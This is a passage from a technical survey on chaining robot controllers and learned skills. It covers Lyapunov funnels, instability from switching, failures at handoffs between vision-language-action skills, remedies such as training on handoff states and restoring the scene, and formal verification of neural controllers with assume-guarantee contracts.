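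With a library of 40 manoeuvres, the plane got through 14 of 15 obstacle courses. About a third of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than its wingspan. In the one failure, it clipped a pole near the end of the flight because the chosen manoeuvre had pushed the controls to their physical limits, which the researchers had left out of the computation to save time. The room was so small that each flight used a single funnel, so the flights tested whether the planner could choose a good funnel. The evidence for chaining funnels comes from simulations. *PiP-X* (2022) uses a similar library to replan in changing environments.

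### Conservative regions and rising costs

Because proved regions are smaller than real ones, the containment rule rules out some chains that would work. Burridge and colleagues found that Lyapunov functions based on linear approximations gave "disappointingly small" regions compared with what the robot could do. A designer can fill the gaps with more controllers, but each needs its own region and containment checks.

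The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of state variables. To test whether a polynomial of degree 6 is a sum of squares, a solver works with a matrix that has one row for every product of variables up to degree 3. The matrix has 455 rows for 12 variables and 5,456 for 30. Majumdar and Tedrake's funnels took 5 to 10 minutes each to compute for a ground vehicle with four state variables and 20 to 25 minutes for the quadrotor. The funnel for the single manoeuvre of the real plane took about an hour.

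### When switching makes stable controllers unstable

The containment rule also assumes that each controller stays in charge until it has brought the system into the region of the next one on the list. If something keeps interrupting the controllers, the system can run away even though every controller is stable on its own. The standard example uses two controllers for a system with two state variables, x and y:

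Controller 1: ẋ = −0.1x + y, ẏ = −4x − 0.1y

Controller 2: ẋ = −0.1x + 4y, ẏ = −x − 0.1y

Under either controller alone, the state spirals in towards zero from any starting point, and its distance from zero shrinks by 27% with each full turn. But the spirals are stretched, so the distance can grow during part of a turn. Controller 1 carries the state from (1, 0) to about (0, −1.85) in a quarter-turn, and would bring it closer to zero in the next. If controller 2 takes over after the first quarter-turn, it carries the state out to about (−3.42, 0) instead. Switching at every quarter-turn multiplies the distance by almost 12 per full turn.

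Both controllers' regions of attraction cover the whole plane, so every switch in this example happens inside the next controller's region. Checking only that the current state lies in that region would therefore not reveal the problem, which arises because each controller has its own Lyapunov function, and one function can rise while the other falls.

One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which each controller must stay in charge. Take V₁ = x² + y²/4 for controller 1 and V₂ = x²/4 + y² for controller 2. Each falls by a factor of e^(−0.2t) while its own controller runs. At a switch, the value of the new function is at most four times that of the old one. A dwell time τ is therefore long enough if

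4 · e^(−0.2τ) < 1,

which means about seven seconds. Each period in charge then more than cancels the jump at the switch. If the regions are limited, the designer must also check that the state is inside the next region at every switch. Another remedy is to find a single function that falls under both controllers, in which case they can alternate as fast as they like. No such function exists for this pair, since switching can make the system unstable.

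A dwell time is awkward when a robot has to react quickly to a hazard. In theory, the priority list of Burridge and colleagues needs no dwell time, because control only moves up the list, but they warn that modelling errors could still make the robot cycle among controllers. The controller of Tedrake and colleagues follows one branch of the tree until it ends, unless a disturbance pushes the system out of its funnel. They found that constantly searching for the best branch can make the controller switch back and forth rapidly, or "chatter".

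### Neural controllers and learned Lyapunov functions

A neural network controller's equations are usually too complicated for an engineer to guess a good V, so researchers often train a second network to serve as V. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train both networks together in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, sampling states and penalizing the networks wherever V fails to be positive or to fall by a required margin. As with any learned certificate, a separate check must cover the states between the samples.

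One kind of check uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for a state that violates the conditions or proves that none exists. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a neural network to a quadratic function and checks the sum this way. On benchmark systems, the proved regions were much less conservative than those from traditional Lyapunov methods.

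Wei and colleagues use branch and bound instead. Their program divides the region into pieces, computes a worst-case bound on V̇ for each, and subdivides any piece whose bound is inconclusive. They limit how steeply the networks can change, which tightens the bounds and lets the program settle larger pieces at once. Their theory also covers disturbances. V only has to fall outside a small ball around the goal for the system to end up in a somewhat larger ball and stay there. This gives both sets that chaining requires, a region where the controller may start and a ball in which it ends.

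The systems are still small. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves that a neural controller can hold an iron ball at a set height in a magnetic field, a problem with three state variables. An SMT solver checked the Lyapunov conditions over the chosen region, and a separate calculation covered the states close to the goal. The Lyapunov function V also decreased in many states outside the proved region, which suggests that the controller works from more states than the proof covers. Wei and colleagues simulated six systems, including a cart balancing a pole, a robot arm, and a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, which engineers usually model with six variables.

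Dividing each variable's range into just ten parts gives 1,000 pieces for the iron ball, a million for a six-variable quadrotor and a trillion for Majumdar and Tedrake's aeroplane. Branch and bound avoids much of this work by not splitting easy pieces, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of variables. *SCORE* (2026) certifies regions of attraction statistically instead of proving them, so its results depend on how the test states were sampled.

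All these proofs need a list of state variables and equations for how they change, whether engineers derive the equations from physics or fit them to data. A skill that picks up boxes using camera images usually lacks variables and equations for some of the things that affect its success, such as the lighting or the way a box is lying. The containment rule still applies, but engineers have to estimate the skill's entry and exit sets from runs, much as Burridge and colleagues did with their ping-pong ball.

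## What happens at handoffs between learned skills

When a skill is learned from camera images, engineers usually know only which starting states they used to train and test it. In practice those states serve as the skill's entry set, but nothing ensures that the previous skill ends in one of them.

### Why a reliable skill fails in a chain

Suppose a person demonstrates "return" 200 times by steering the supply robot back to the counter, and a neural network learns to imitate the demonstrations. Every demonstration starts with the robot squarely in front of a tidy shelf, holding the box. However, "fetch" sometimes ends with the robot at an angle and two other boxes on the floor. This still meets the requirement for "fetch", "at the shelf, holding the box", but the training data for "return" contain no images of such a scene, so the network's commands may be wrong from the first step.

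Another well-known weakness of imitation is compounding error within a single skill. Each small mistake moves the robot away from the demonstrated states, which makes the next mistake likely to be larger, so the robot drifts further the longer the skill runs. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* explains that the handoff problem can arise without any mistake, because a legitimate end state of one skill can already lie outside the training data of the next. Cutting a long task into shorter skills therefore reduces compounding error but adds handoffs. If something interrupts a skill before it finishes, even its exit condition may not hold, and *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that existing methods for bridging two skills do not cover this case.

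Many of the changes that make the next skill fail are side effects that a planner would ignore. Planning programs describe a skill by its preconditions and its effects. "Move the bowl to the cabinet" requires the bowl to be on the table and results in the bowl being on the cabinet. Neither list includes whether the bowl has a potato in it. But the camera shows the potato, and a network trained only on empty bowls may fail to move a bowl that contains one. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BOSS*, call this "observation space shift". They made one such change to each of 44 simulated household tasks and tested four imitation-learning methods. Average success fell by 67%, 35%, 34% and 54% relative to the unchanged scenes. The last figure is for OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training on a larger and more varied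 set of scenes did not solve the problem.

A planner could therefore confirm every listed precondition and still start a skill that fails. The skill also depends on everything else that affects its camera images, and nobody has written those conditions down.

### Three-skill chains in a simulated kitchen

In the BOSS test, a program changed the scene. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the same 44 tasks, known as BOSS-44, but let the preceding skills change the scene. They ran chains of three skills, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting the bowl in the cabinet. Each skill was a separate network controlling a simulated arm.

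The experiments focused on ten three-skill chains built from 13 skills. Tested alone from their usual start states, these skills succeeded 79% of the time on average (range 35% to 100%). In the chains, the first skill succeeded in 88.5% of runs, the first two in 34.3%, and all three in 7.6%. If each skill succeeded 79% of the time independently of the others, about 49% of runs would complete the chain (0.79³). But the second skill succeeded in only 39% of the runs that reached it, and the third in 22%.

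Wagh and colleagues selected these ten chains, the worst of 20, because each had a full-chain success rate of 30% or less. The rate across all 20 was 28.6%, which implies about 50% for the other ten. The loss was therefore concentrated in particular combinations, and a designer who tested only the better ten might not have noticed it.

Retrying didn't fix the failures at handoffs, so bad luck doesn't explain them. In one test from ordinary start states, allowing eight attempts instead of one raised success from 35% to 100%, but all eight attempts from the handoff states failed.

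To find the cause, the researchers waited until a skill stalled, then used the simulator to move chosen parts of the scene back to where they had been in training, and let the skill continue. "Secondary objects" are those the next skill does not handle.

| What the simulator reset | Full-chain success (100 runs) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2% |
| Arm and secondary objects | 26.8% |
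| Everything | 51.8% |

Drawers and secondary objects were the main problem at handoffs. Resetting both together helped more than the sum of the gains from resetting each alone, which was only about 35%. The object that the next skill had to handle was less of a problem because it was usually within about a centimetre of its normal position.

With everything reset, the chains succeeded about as often as they would if each skill's success were independent of the others. The second and third skills succeeded in 75% and 77% of the runs that reached them, close to the 79% they averaged when run alone. This is strong evidence that the start states caused most of the loss. The reset also gave a stalled skill another attempt, but when the researchers allowed extra attempts without resetting the scene, full-chain success was only 12.9%.

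Resetting the arm has only a small effect in this simulator, but the arm already returns to its home position at every handoff, so the experiment measures only what goes wrong after that. In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, where the arm stayed wherever the first skill had left it, moving it home recovered most of the lost success. Both the arm's position and the state of the scene can therefore make a chain of skills fail. The arm's position is much easier to fix, because a robot can usually move its own arm home, whereas closing a drawer or putting back a bottle takes another skill.

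### Ten household tasks

*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* describes longer chains of skills in BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of simulated household activities. A software agent chose the skills, and a vision-language model used the robot's camera images to determine whether each skill had finished. When a skill failed, the agent could retry it or change the plan.

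When started from states saved at the beginning of demonstrated skills, "pick up" succeeded in 28 of 29 runs, "move to" in 27 of 35, "place in" in 11 of 13 and "close door" in 4 of 6. "Place on" succeeded in all six runs, but with so few runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 32% at 90% confidence.

The researchers then ran ten complete tasks three times each. On average the robot completed 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan. It completed half of the four steps needed to turn on a radio and none of the twelve needed to hide Easter eggs.

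The two sets of results can't be compared directly. For the separate skills, the vision-language model judged success and people reviewed its decisions. For the complete tasks, one person watched the videos and counted completed steps, giving no credit for a valid plan that differed from the reference. The robot would also complete a smaller share of a longer plan even if handoffs did no harm. The separate skills succeeded in 90 of 104 runs, or 87%. If every step of a twelve-step plan succeeded at that rate and the first failure ended the run, the robot would complete about 44% of the plan on average. The gap between 44% and the observed 19.5% is a rough but fairer indication of how much chaining reduced progress, and it may be an underestimate because the real robot was allowed to retry.

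In one round of the ten tasks, 130 attempts at a skill failed. According to the vision-language model's explanations, 58 failed because of poor control, such as a grasp that did not close, 37 because the robot did not find the right object, and 35 because it stopped too far away for the next skill. In an earlier version of the system, "move to" could end once the robot had reached the right area. When the target also had to be within arm's reach, the robot solved one task out of ten, up from none, but with one run per task, this difference is too small to establish an improvement.

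The idea behind the change is still sound. A skill's stopping condition should include whatever the next skill needs. For example, the object must be within reach before "pick up", and the handle must be within reach before "open door". The researchers propose checking a separate readiness condition for each type of next skill but have not yet tested this. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) supports the general approach. Its policy was reliable near the poses from which its training runs had started, and an agent could not reliably hand over to a policy without an explicit boundary marking where that policy was reliable.

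### Training on the predecessor's end states

A skill that fails because its start states are unfamiliar can be trained on those states. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* does this for a simulated arm that reaches for a cube, grasps it and lifts it. After training "reach", the researchers ran it 500 times and saved the complete simulator state at the end of every successful run. They trained "grasp" from a random selection of these states, then "lift" from the successful end states of "grasp". As the first section noted, handoffs in this chain reduced success only slightly.

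This remedy allows a statistical guarantee to carry over. For two skills,

Pr(both succeed) = Pr(first succeeds) × Pr(second succeeds from a successful end state of the first).

If engineers measure the second factor on a fresh sample of those end states, they can multiply lower bounds on the two factors to get a lower bound for the chain. The second bound only has to hold on average over the states that the first skill produces, so it is easier to obtain than a bound on the worst-case rate, which Neary and colleagues need.

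But the result applies only to one order of skills, and only while the earlier skills stay the same. Retraining "reach" would change where it ends, so the tests of "grasp" would no longer apply. Checking every pair of skills isn't enough either, because the states in which "grasp" ends depend on the states in which it started. The containment rule from the previous section avoids this problem by requiring every possible end state to be acceptable as a starting state for the next skill, but it needs known entry and exit sets.

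New tasks also need new training, so reusing old skills is useful but isn't zero-shot composition. To stack one cube on another, the researchers kept the existing skills and trained a "place" skill from the states in which "lift" had ended. The full task then succeeded in 71.6% of runs.

Training on handoff states doesn't always help much. Wagh and colleagues retrained their kitchen skills on 581 demonstrations that started from handoff states, which raised full-chain success from 7.6% to only 11.4%. With about ten times as many demonstrations, success was 11.7%.

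### Moving the end states instead

Widening a skill's entry set can cause problems for later skills. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports that a skill that starts from more varied states often ends in more varied states too. The next skill must then cover an even larger set, and the sets keep growing along the chain. In furniture assembly, for instance, an early skill might scatter parts across the workspace, and every later skill would have to handle the scattered parts.

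Their method also changes where each skill ends. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell apart states from which the next skill succeeds and states in which the current skill ends. The current skill then earned extra reward for ending in states that the discriminator rated as good starting points. They alternated between updating the skills and the discriminators. In simulation, widening the entry sets alone gave success rates of 0% for assembling a chair and 59% for a table. Also changing where the skills end raised these rates to 56% and 87%.

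The method, called terminal-state regularization, does not guarantee that a skill's end states lie inside the next skill's entry set. The extra reward is one term in a weighted sum, so a skill may still end outside that set if doing so earns more reward from the other terms. The discriminator is also a learned approximation and can misclassify a state.

A newer method leaves the skills unchanged and adjusts the robot's movements just before the handoff. *SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses policies that can generate different short movements from the same camera image. Near the end of a skill, the robot generates several of these, predicts where each would leave the arm and hand, and carries out the one that ends closest to the recorded start states of the next skill. It repeats this until the distance falls below a threshold or the time runs out.

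They tested it on a real arm with a robotic hand in three tasks, one of which was unscrewing a nut and putting it in a container, with 20 trials each. Steering raised average success from 5% to 27%. Multiplying the skills' separate success rates gives about 30%, so steering removed most of the loss at the handoffs, and most of the remaining failures came from weaknesses in the skills themselves.

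The robot can check during the run whether the distance is below the threshold, which would mean its joints are close to a recorded starting position. However, the distance covers only the wrist, arm and hand. A robot could meet the threshold in front of an open drawer that should be closed, so steering would not address the main cause of failure in the kitchen chains. Steering also depends on the first skill generating at least one suitable movement.

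*Long-VLA* (2025) instead limits how much a changed scene affects the network. The network uses the camera overlooking the scene while the arm approaches an object, then the gripper camera while the arm handles it. In real-world tests, the robot put all eight blocks in a bowl in nearly 25% of runs, but never did so with the original model. Again, this is a measured improvement without a guarantee.

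### Restoring the scene

The kitchen experiment suggests undoing the side effects before the next skill continues. Wagh and colleagues built a system that does this without access to the simulator's hidden state. One network estimates the current skill's progress from camera images and signals when progress stops. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of recorded failures, then moves the drawer back to its usual position. The arm returns to its home position, and the original skill, which has been trained further on imperfectly restored scenes, runs again.

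Full-chain success on the ten worst chains rose from 7.6% to 26.5%, about half the 51.8% achieved with an exact reset. The statistical evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.047 across ten chains), and neither the restoration policy nor the additional training produced a significant gain on its own.

The benefit of restoration also depended on what the next skill had to do. In two chains, an open drawer blocked a skill that did not involve the drawer, and restoration raised success from about 0% to 28%. In another chain, the next skill operated the drawer, so restoring the drawer undid that skill's work and reduced success from 32% to 21%. Three chains stayed at 0% because the obstacle was a loose object, which the policy could not move. A separate policy for moving objects also had trouble at handoffs. It succeeded 65% of the time when tested alone, but chains that used it succeeded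 only about 10% of the time.

Restoration makes sense only for changes that neither the next skill nor the overall task needs. For example, if the task is to put the potato in the bowl and then move the bowl to the cabinet, emptying the bowl would help the second skill but ruin the task. In the kitchen test, the simulator moves on as soon as a skill reaches its goal, so closing a drawer that an earlier skill opened doesn't count as a failure. If the drawer also had to be open at the end, the robot could close it only if it opened it again later.

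The system does not guarantee success. The researchers set the alarm threshold with a statistical method that normally limits the rate of false alarms, but that limit holds only for data resembling the successful demonstrations used for calibration. Handoff states differ from those demonstrations, so the researchers chose the final setting from measured results. On a real robot arm, the alarm did not do measurably better than chance when it used an outside camera, which often could not show whether a grasp had failed. Restoration rescued 3 of 21 flagged attempts, compared with 0 of 19 without it.

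### Training for every order of subtasks

All these remedies assume that someone knows which skill comes next, but a library of skills is most useful when users can put the skills in any order. In *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the problem as a game and train the skills for the worst possible order.

One example is a small simulated racing car. Tracks are built from five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. The car has one skill for each kind, and a task is any sequence of segments. In the game, the first player controls the car. Whenever the car completes a segment, the second player, the adversary, sees where the car is and picks the next segment to minimize the car's total reward.

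This changes what counts as a good ending. Suppose the car can leave a left-hand bend either close to a wall or in the middle of the track. From beside the wall, the rest of the race is worth 0.9 if another left-hand bend follows but only 0.3 if a right-hand bend follows. From the middle, it is worth 0.8 in both cases. Training on tracks with only left-hand bends would favour the wall. In the game, the value of completing a segment in state s is

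V(s) = the minimum, over all possible next segments σ, of V(s, σ),

so the wall is worth 0.3, the middle is worth 0.8, and the car learns to finish in the middle. Each skill learns to leave the car in a state that suits every possible successor.

Let J be the car's expected discounted reward on the worst fixed sequence of segments, and let J_G be its expected reward against the best adversary in the game. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that, for any set of skills,

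J ≥ J_G.

This is because the adversary can choose to follow any fixed sequence. It can also adapt each choice to the car's position, which can only make things harder for the car. The single number J_G is therefore a guarantee for every order, including untested ones. With five kinds of segment, there are about 300 quadrillion sequences of length 25, which is too many to test.

The researchers also prove that repeatedly updating the values converges to the best possible J_G when there are finitely many states and actions. Because the car's position and speed vary continuously, they used neural networks for it, and they have no such proof for those. In tests on sequences of up to 25 segments, their two algorithms completed more segments than four alternatives, both when the segments were chosen at random and when a search program looked for sequences that would make the car fail.

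One of the alternatives trained each skill on the end states of the others, much like the remedy described earlier, but didn't train the skills to end in states that suit the next skill. It could not handle long sequences. Training a skill from a bad start state doesn't necessarily make its task achievable from there. In a second test environment, where a robot moves through a series of rooms, skills trained this way sometimes left through the left half of a doorway, from which the right-hand exit of the next room was hard to reach.

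The theorem is the strongest guarantee among these remedies, but it is hard to use for the car. Using it requires the true value of J_G or a lower bound on it. A search program that misses the worst sequence overestimates J_G, so the successful tests don't supply the bound. The guarantee is also about average reward, so it doesn't rule out an occasional crash unless the reward penalizes crashes heavily enough and the bound is tight enough to exclude them. Finally, it covers only the subtasks in the game. Adding a hairpin bend to the five segments gives the adversary another choice, which can lower J_G, so the existing skills may need retraining whenever the library grows.

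### Test scores from the wrong start states

A designer might test several versions of a skill and let the robot use the one with the best score, but this works only if the test states resemble the states at the handoff. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning*, express this requirement with two sets. W contains the states from which a policy succeeds with at least a chosen probability, and A contains the states in which the policy can be used, according to its description. Reliable chaining requires A to lie inside W. If A is much smaller than W, the robot misses chances to use a skill that would have worked.

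In their system, a language-model agent builds several versions of each skill, each with different assumptions, such as that a grasp depends only on the gripper's position relative to the object. The agent tests each version from the start states in the demonstrations and writes a report. A second agent uses each version's description and report to choose which one to run.

On one simulated task, in which the robot had to uncover a peg and insert it, the researchers moved the objects outside the range of the demonstrations. The system succeeded in all 8 layouts without the test reports, but in only 1 of 8 with them. The report had led the agent away from a version that worked well under the actual handoff rules and toward another one. On the other four tasks, the system did better with reports, succeeding in 19 of 32 layouts compared with 13 without them. The system with reports also had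 four versions of each skill instead of three, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reports.

Unlike actual use, the tests started only from demonstrated states. They also checked the result after a fixed time, whereas at run time the agent could stop a skill as soon as a chosen condition held. Jiang and colleagues recommend testing with starting states and handoff rules that match those in deployment. For an untried combination of skills, engineers would first have to predict those states.

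## Verifying learned controllers one at a time with contracts

Engineers can decide in advance where a skill must end and then prove that it ends there, rather than predict where it will end. The entry set and the required exit set become part of the skill's contract.

### Assumptions, guarantees and refinement

A component meets a contract C = (A, G) if its guarantee G holds whenever its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. If the surroundings violate A, the component may do anything. For a skill, A usually covers the starting state and the disturbances during the run, such as wind or wheel slip. G covers what the skill avoids and where it ends.

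A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if

A implies A′, and G′ implies G whenever A holds.

The refined contract has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee, so a component that meets it can replace any component that meets the original. For example, a turn that works from anywhere within 10 cm of the centre line and ends within 2 cm of it can replace one that works from within 5 cm and ends within 5 cm.

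When two components work together, their combined guarantee is "G₁ and G₂". The combined assumption A must be strong enough that A together with G₂ implies A₁, and A together with G₁ implies A₂. If each component relies on the other's guarantee, the argument can become circular and needs extra conditions, which a later section covers. Skills in a sequence avoid the problem because the first finishes before the second starts.

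Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, state the basic proof rule. They write ⟨A, M, P⟩ to mean that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Then

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩,

where "true" means that there is no assumption and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the combined system. In other words, if M₁ guarantees P under assumption A, and M₂ guarantees A, then together they guarantee P.

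Suppose a model car must drive along a straight corridor under controller M₂, then turn right under controller M₁. An engineer has proved that M₁ gets the car round the bend without touching a wall (P) if the car arrives between 0.70 and 0.90 metres from the left-hand wall, pointing within 1° of straight ahead (A). From the car's fixed starting position, M₂ always brings it safely to the bend, between 0.75 and 0.85 metres from that wall and within 0.5° of straight ahead. These ranges fall within those in A, so the rule applies and the whole drive is safe.

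If a retrained M₂ delivers the car between 0.72 and 0.88 metres from the wall, the drive is still safe and M₁ needs no new check. If the new range extends to 0.92 metres, the proof no longer applies, although the car may still get round the bend.

### Checking a neural controller in a closed loop

The difficult part is proving that a neural network meets its contract. The network's output moves the car, which changes the next sensor reading and therefore the next output, so a reachability analysis program has to follow this whole loop, not just check the network. Starting from the full entry set, it computes at each step every output the network could produce and every state the car could then reach. If no set of reachable states touches a wall and the last one lies inside the exit set, the contract holds for the model.

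The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the program uses larger sets with simpler shapes. This overapproximation can't miss a real collision, but it can produce false alarms. Suppose a controller halves the car's offset x from the centre line at every step by subtracting 0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. After one step, x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A crude program that records only the range of each quantity would add the largest x, 1, to the largest correction, 0.5, although the two never occur together, and get a range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed one is about ±58. Real tools track much of the dependence between quantities, but some error remains and can build up over a long run.

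Splitting the entry set into small pieces and checking each one reduces the error but takes many more computations. Contracts keep each run short, and the proof for the next skill starts from that skill's own entry set, so errors don't build up along the chain. But each entry set must be large enough to contain the previous skill's exit states plus the approximation error.

### One proof for every race track

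Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, used this approach to prove that a simulated racing car never hits a wall on any track built from five kinds of segment: straights, and 90-degree and 120-degree turns to either side. This guarantee covers every run of the model, whereas the one described in the previous section, for a similar car, was about average reward.

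The car's state is its position, direction and speed, but the controllers receive only the distances to the walls along 21 laser rays. The researchers trained one small network for 90-degree right turns and another for 120-degree ones. They mirrored these for left turns and reused the 90-degree controller on the straights. Further networks, together called the mode predictor, use the laser distances to predict which segment the car is in, which determines the controller that runs. The prediction is sometimes wrong because a distant bend can look like a straight. The proof therefore covers the controllers and the predictor together, including any wrong predictions.

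Each segment has an entry set and an exit set, which the researchers call its pre-region and post-region. There are two conditions to prove:

- From every state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without touching a wall or leaving the segment anywhere else.
- From every state in the post-region, the car passes into the pre-region of whichever segment comes next.

If the car starts in the pre-region of a segment, these conditions guarantee that it drives through that segment safely and into the pre-region of the next, and so on indefinitely. They also guarantee that the car finishes every segment it enters, which is a liveness property.

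The proof covers any track because all five kinds of segment have the same pre-region. A car that leaves one segment correctly therefore enters the next correctly, regardless of the number and order of the segments. The shared region is small. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the car must enter between 0.75 and 0.83 metres from the left-hand wall, pointing within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, at exactly 2.4 metres per second. The verification used slightly larger regions to leave room for approximation error. The researchers designed the training reward to bring the car back to suitable positions, and tried three or four reward functions before the verification succeeded.

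Verification also took a lot of computation. The researchers split the entry set for each turn into 1,000 pieces, which took 6 to 12 hours each on average. The four turns therefore needed about 36,500 hours of computation, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if each piece occupied one core. The neural networks took only about 5% of this time. The main difficulty was that a laser ray might hit either of two walls, so the program had to follow both possibilities. Because the computation time grows exponentially with the number of rays, the researchers used 21 rays instead of the 1,081 in a full scan.

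The controller acts ten times a second, so it may respond to a new segment up to a tenth of a second late. Allowing for this delay made the entry set about 25 cm longer and multiplied the computation by about 175. Without the allowance, each turn needed only 20 pieces, which took two to three hours each.

The guarantee applies to a model in which each ray returns the exact distance and the track contains no other cars. Adding a sixth kind of segment would take more than one new proof, because the mode predictor would have to learn to recognise it and every existing proof depends on the predictor.

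### Finding a verified order for ready-made controllers

A race track determines which segment a car drives next, but a drone that must visit several places can choose the order. In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) start with trained controllers, each meant to fly the drone to one region, and search for an order that provably performs a given task. They assume that the drone obeys known linear equations and that a finite run can complete the task.

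A program first translates the task into an automaton, a diagram whose states record how much of the task the drone has done. For "visit regions 1 and 2 in either order and avoid the obstacles", the states are "neither visited", "only 1 visited", "only 2 visited" and "both visited". Each arrow between states is a reach-avoid task.

The program picks an arrow and computes reachable sets under the matching controller. If the sets avoid the forbidden regions until one lies entirely inside the target, the program accepts the arrow and uses that set as the starting set for the next arrow. Otherwise it goes back and tries another arrow. If it reaches "both visited", it has found a sequence of controllers, with a duration for each, that works from every allowed starting state.

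For this task, the program found that the drone could fly to region 2 and then to region 1, using each controller for three time steps. In a second test, the drone could go to either region, but the researchers had deliberately trained one controller on 100 examples instead of 16,000. The program could not verify that controller and chose the other. In a third test, the program found no solution because the drone had to reach region 1 before region 2, but its controller for region 1 took it through region 2 on the way.

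A valid order may still exist after such a failure. The overapproximated sets may touch an obstacle that the drone would miss. The program also keeps the first controller that works for an arrow, even if another would leave the drone better placed for the next arrow.

A new task requires new verification but no new training. The starting set for each leg depends on what the drone did before, so a result for one order of legs may not apply to another. Engineers can reuse a result only if the new starting set lies inside the old one and the drone has nothing extra to avoid. The race car does not need this repeated verification because every segment begins from the same set.

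*Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to robots with unknown, random dynamics. The extended method needs only a simulator and an upper limit on the disturbances. To estimate where a wheeled robot could be after one step, the program simulates 600,000 states, draws the smallest convex shape around the results and adds a margin of 0.03. The enlarged shape contains the true reachable set with probability at least 0.9996. For a task of 33 steps, the probability that every estimated set contains the corresponding true set is at least 0.9996³³, or about 0.987.

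The paper's stated aim is to satisfy the task with probability 1, but its theorem gives only this lower figure, which falls with every step. The figure is best understood as confidence in the calculation. Every run within the disturbance limit succeeds if all the sets are large enough, but the guarantee is void if any set is too small. The calculation took 66 seconds. Using 50,000 samples reduced this to 12 seconds, but the margin had to grow to 0.1, and the program could no longer verify the second leg.

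The researchers then ran a verified plan on a real robot from 11 starting states. The robot completed the task every time, although some of its paths went slightly outside the computed sets. When they put oil on one wheel, it left the sets and hit an obstacle. The contract assumed that disturbances would stay below 0.002 per step, and the oil probably broke that assumption.

### Bridge predicates

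Reachable sets cover a limited number of steps. To prove that a controller is safe forever, engineers can use an invariant, in this case a set of safe states that no step leaves. Checking this requires combining the network with the equations for its surroundings in one large formula:

(state in the invariant) and (network step) and (surroundings step) imply (next state in the invariant).

General-purpose solvers can handle the surroundings but not a large network, while specialised network verifiers have the opposite problem. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, therefore split the formula in two by adding an intermediate condition, the bridge predicate:

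(state in the invariant) and (network step) imply (bridge)

(bridge) and (surroundings step) imply (next state in the invariant).

This applies the idea behind the basic proof rule to a single step. The bridge is what the network guarantees and the rest of the proof assumes.

The bridge usually has to link the network's outputs to its inputs. Zhou and Tripakis illustrate this with a counter that should go 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. The network outputs −1 to add one and 1 to reset. A bridge that records only "the output is −1 or 1" would allow adding one at 3, which would take the counter to 4. The bridge must also record that the output is 1 when the counter is at 3.

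Their algorithm constructs the bridge automatically. It starts with the whole invariant as one piece and uses a network verifier to bound the network's outputs on that piece. A solver then checks whether any of those outputs could take the system outside the invariant. If the check is inconclusive, the algorithm splits the piece and tries again. It can also prove that a proposed invariant is wrong by finding a piece from which every step leaves the invariant.

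In tests, a network steered an object through a two-dimensional maze. The researchers tried nine network sizes, the largest with 1,024 neurons in each of its two layers, and tested each with and without random variation in how far the object moved. The algorithm settled all 18 cases in 0.4 to 5.2 seconds each, proving 17 and disproving one. Checking the single large formula took up to 50 minutes for small networks and exceeded the one-hour limit for every network with more than 56 neurons per layer.

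These problems have only two state variables, and someone has to propose the invariant. The proof also shows only that the object stays in the safe region, not that it reaches its goal. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2024) proves both properties for a learned spacecraft controller with a sequence of certificates. More recently, *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* applies contracts inside a single network, dividing a large verification problem into a series of smaller ones to save memory.

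### Working out what a perception network must get right

A program can calculate a laser reading from the car's position and the layout of the walls, but nobody has equations that predict every pixel of a photograph from an aeroplane's position, the weather and the dirt on the lens. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues therefore leave the camera out of their analysis and work backwards from the safety requirement.

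Their example is TaxiNet, a network that helps steer an aeroplane along a taxiway. It uses each camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. M₁ consists of the steering controller and the plane's motion, and M₂ consists of the camera and the network. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35° away from it.

The program lets the network's estimates take any value and finds every sequence of estimates that could lead to a violation. Excluding those sequences gives the weakest assumption, which permits all network behaviour that keeps the plane safe and no other. This assumption is less demanding than requiring correct estimates. For example, if the plane is near the right-hand edge and heading further right, any estimate that makes the controller turn left is acceptable. The researchers' industrial partner uses such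 conditions to help write requirements for the network.

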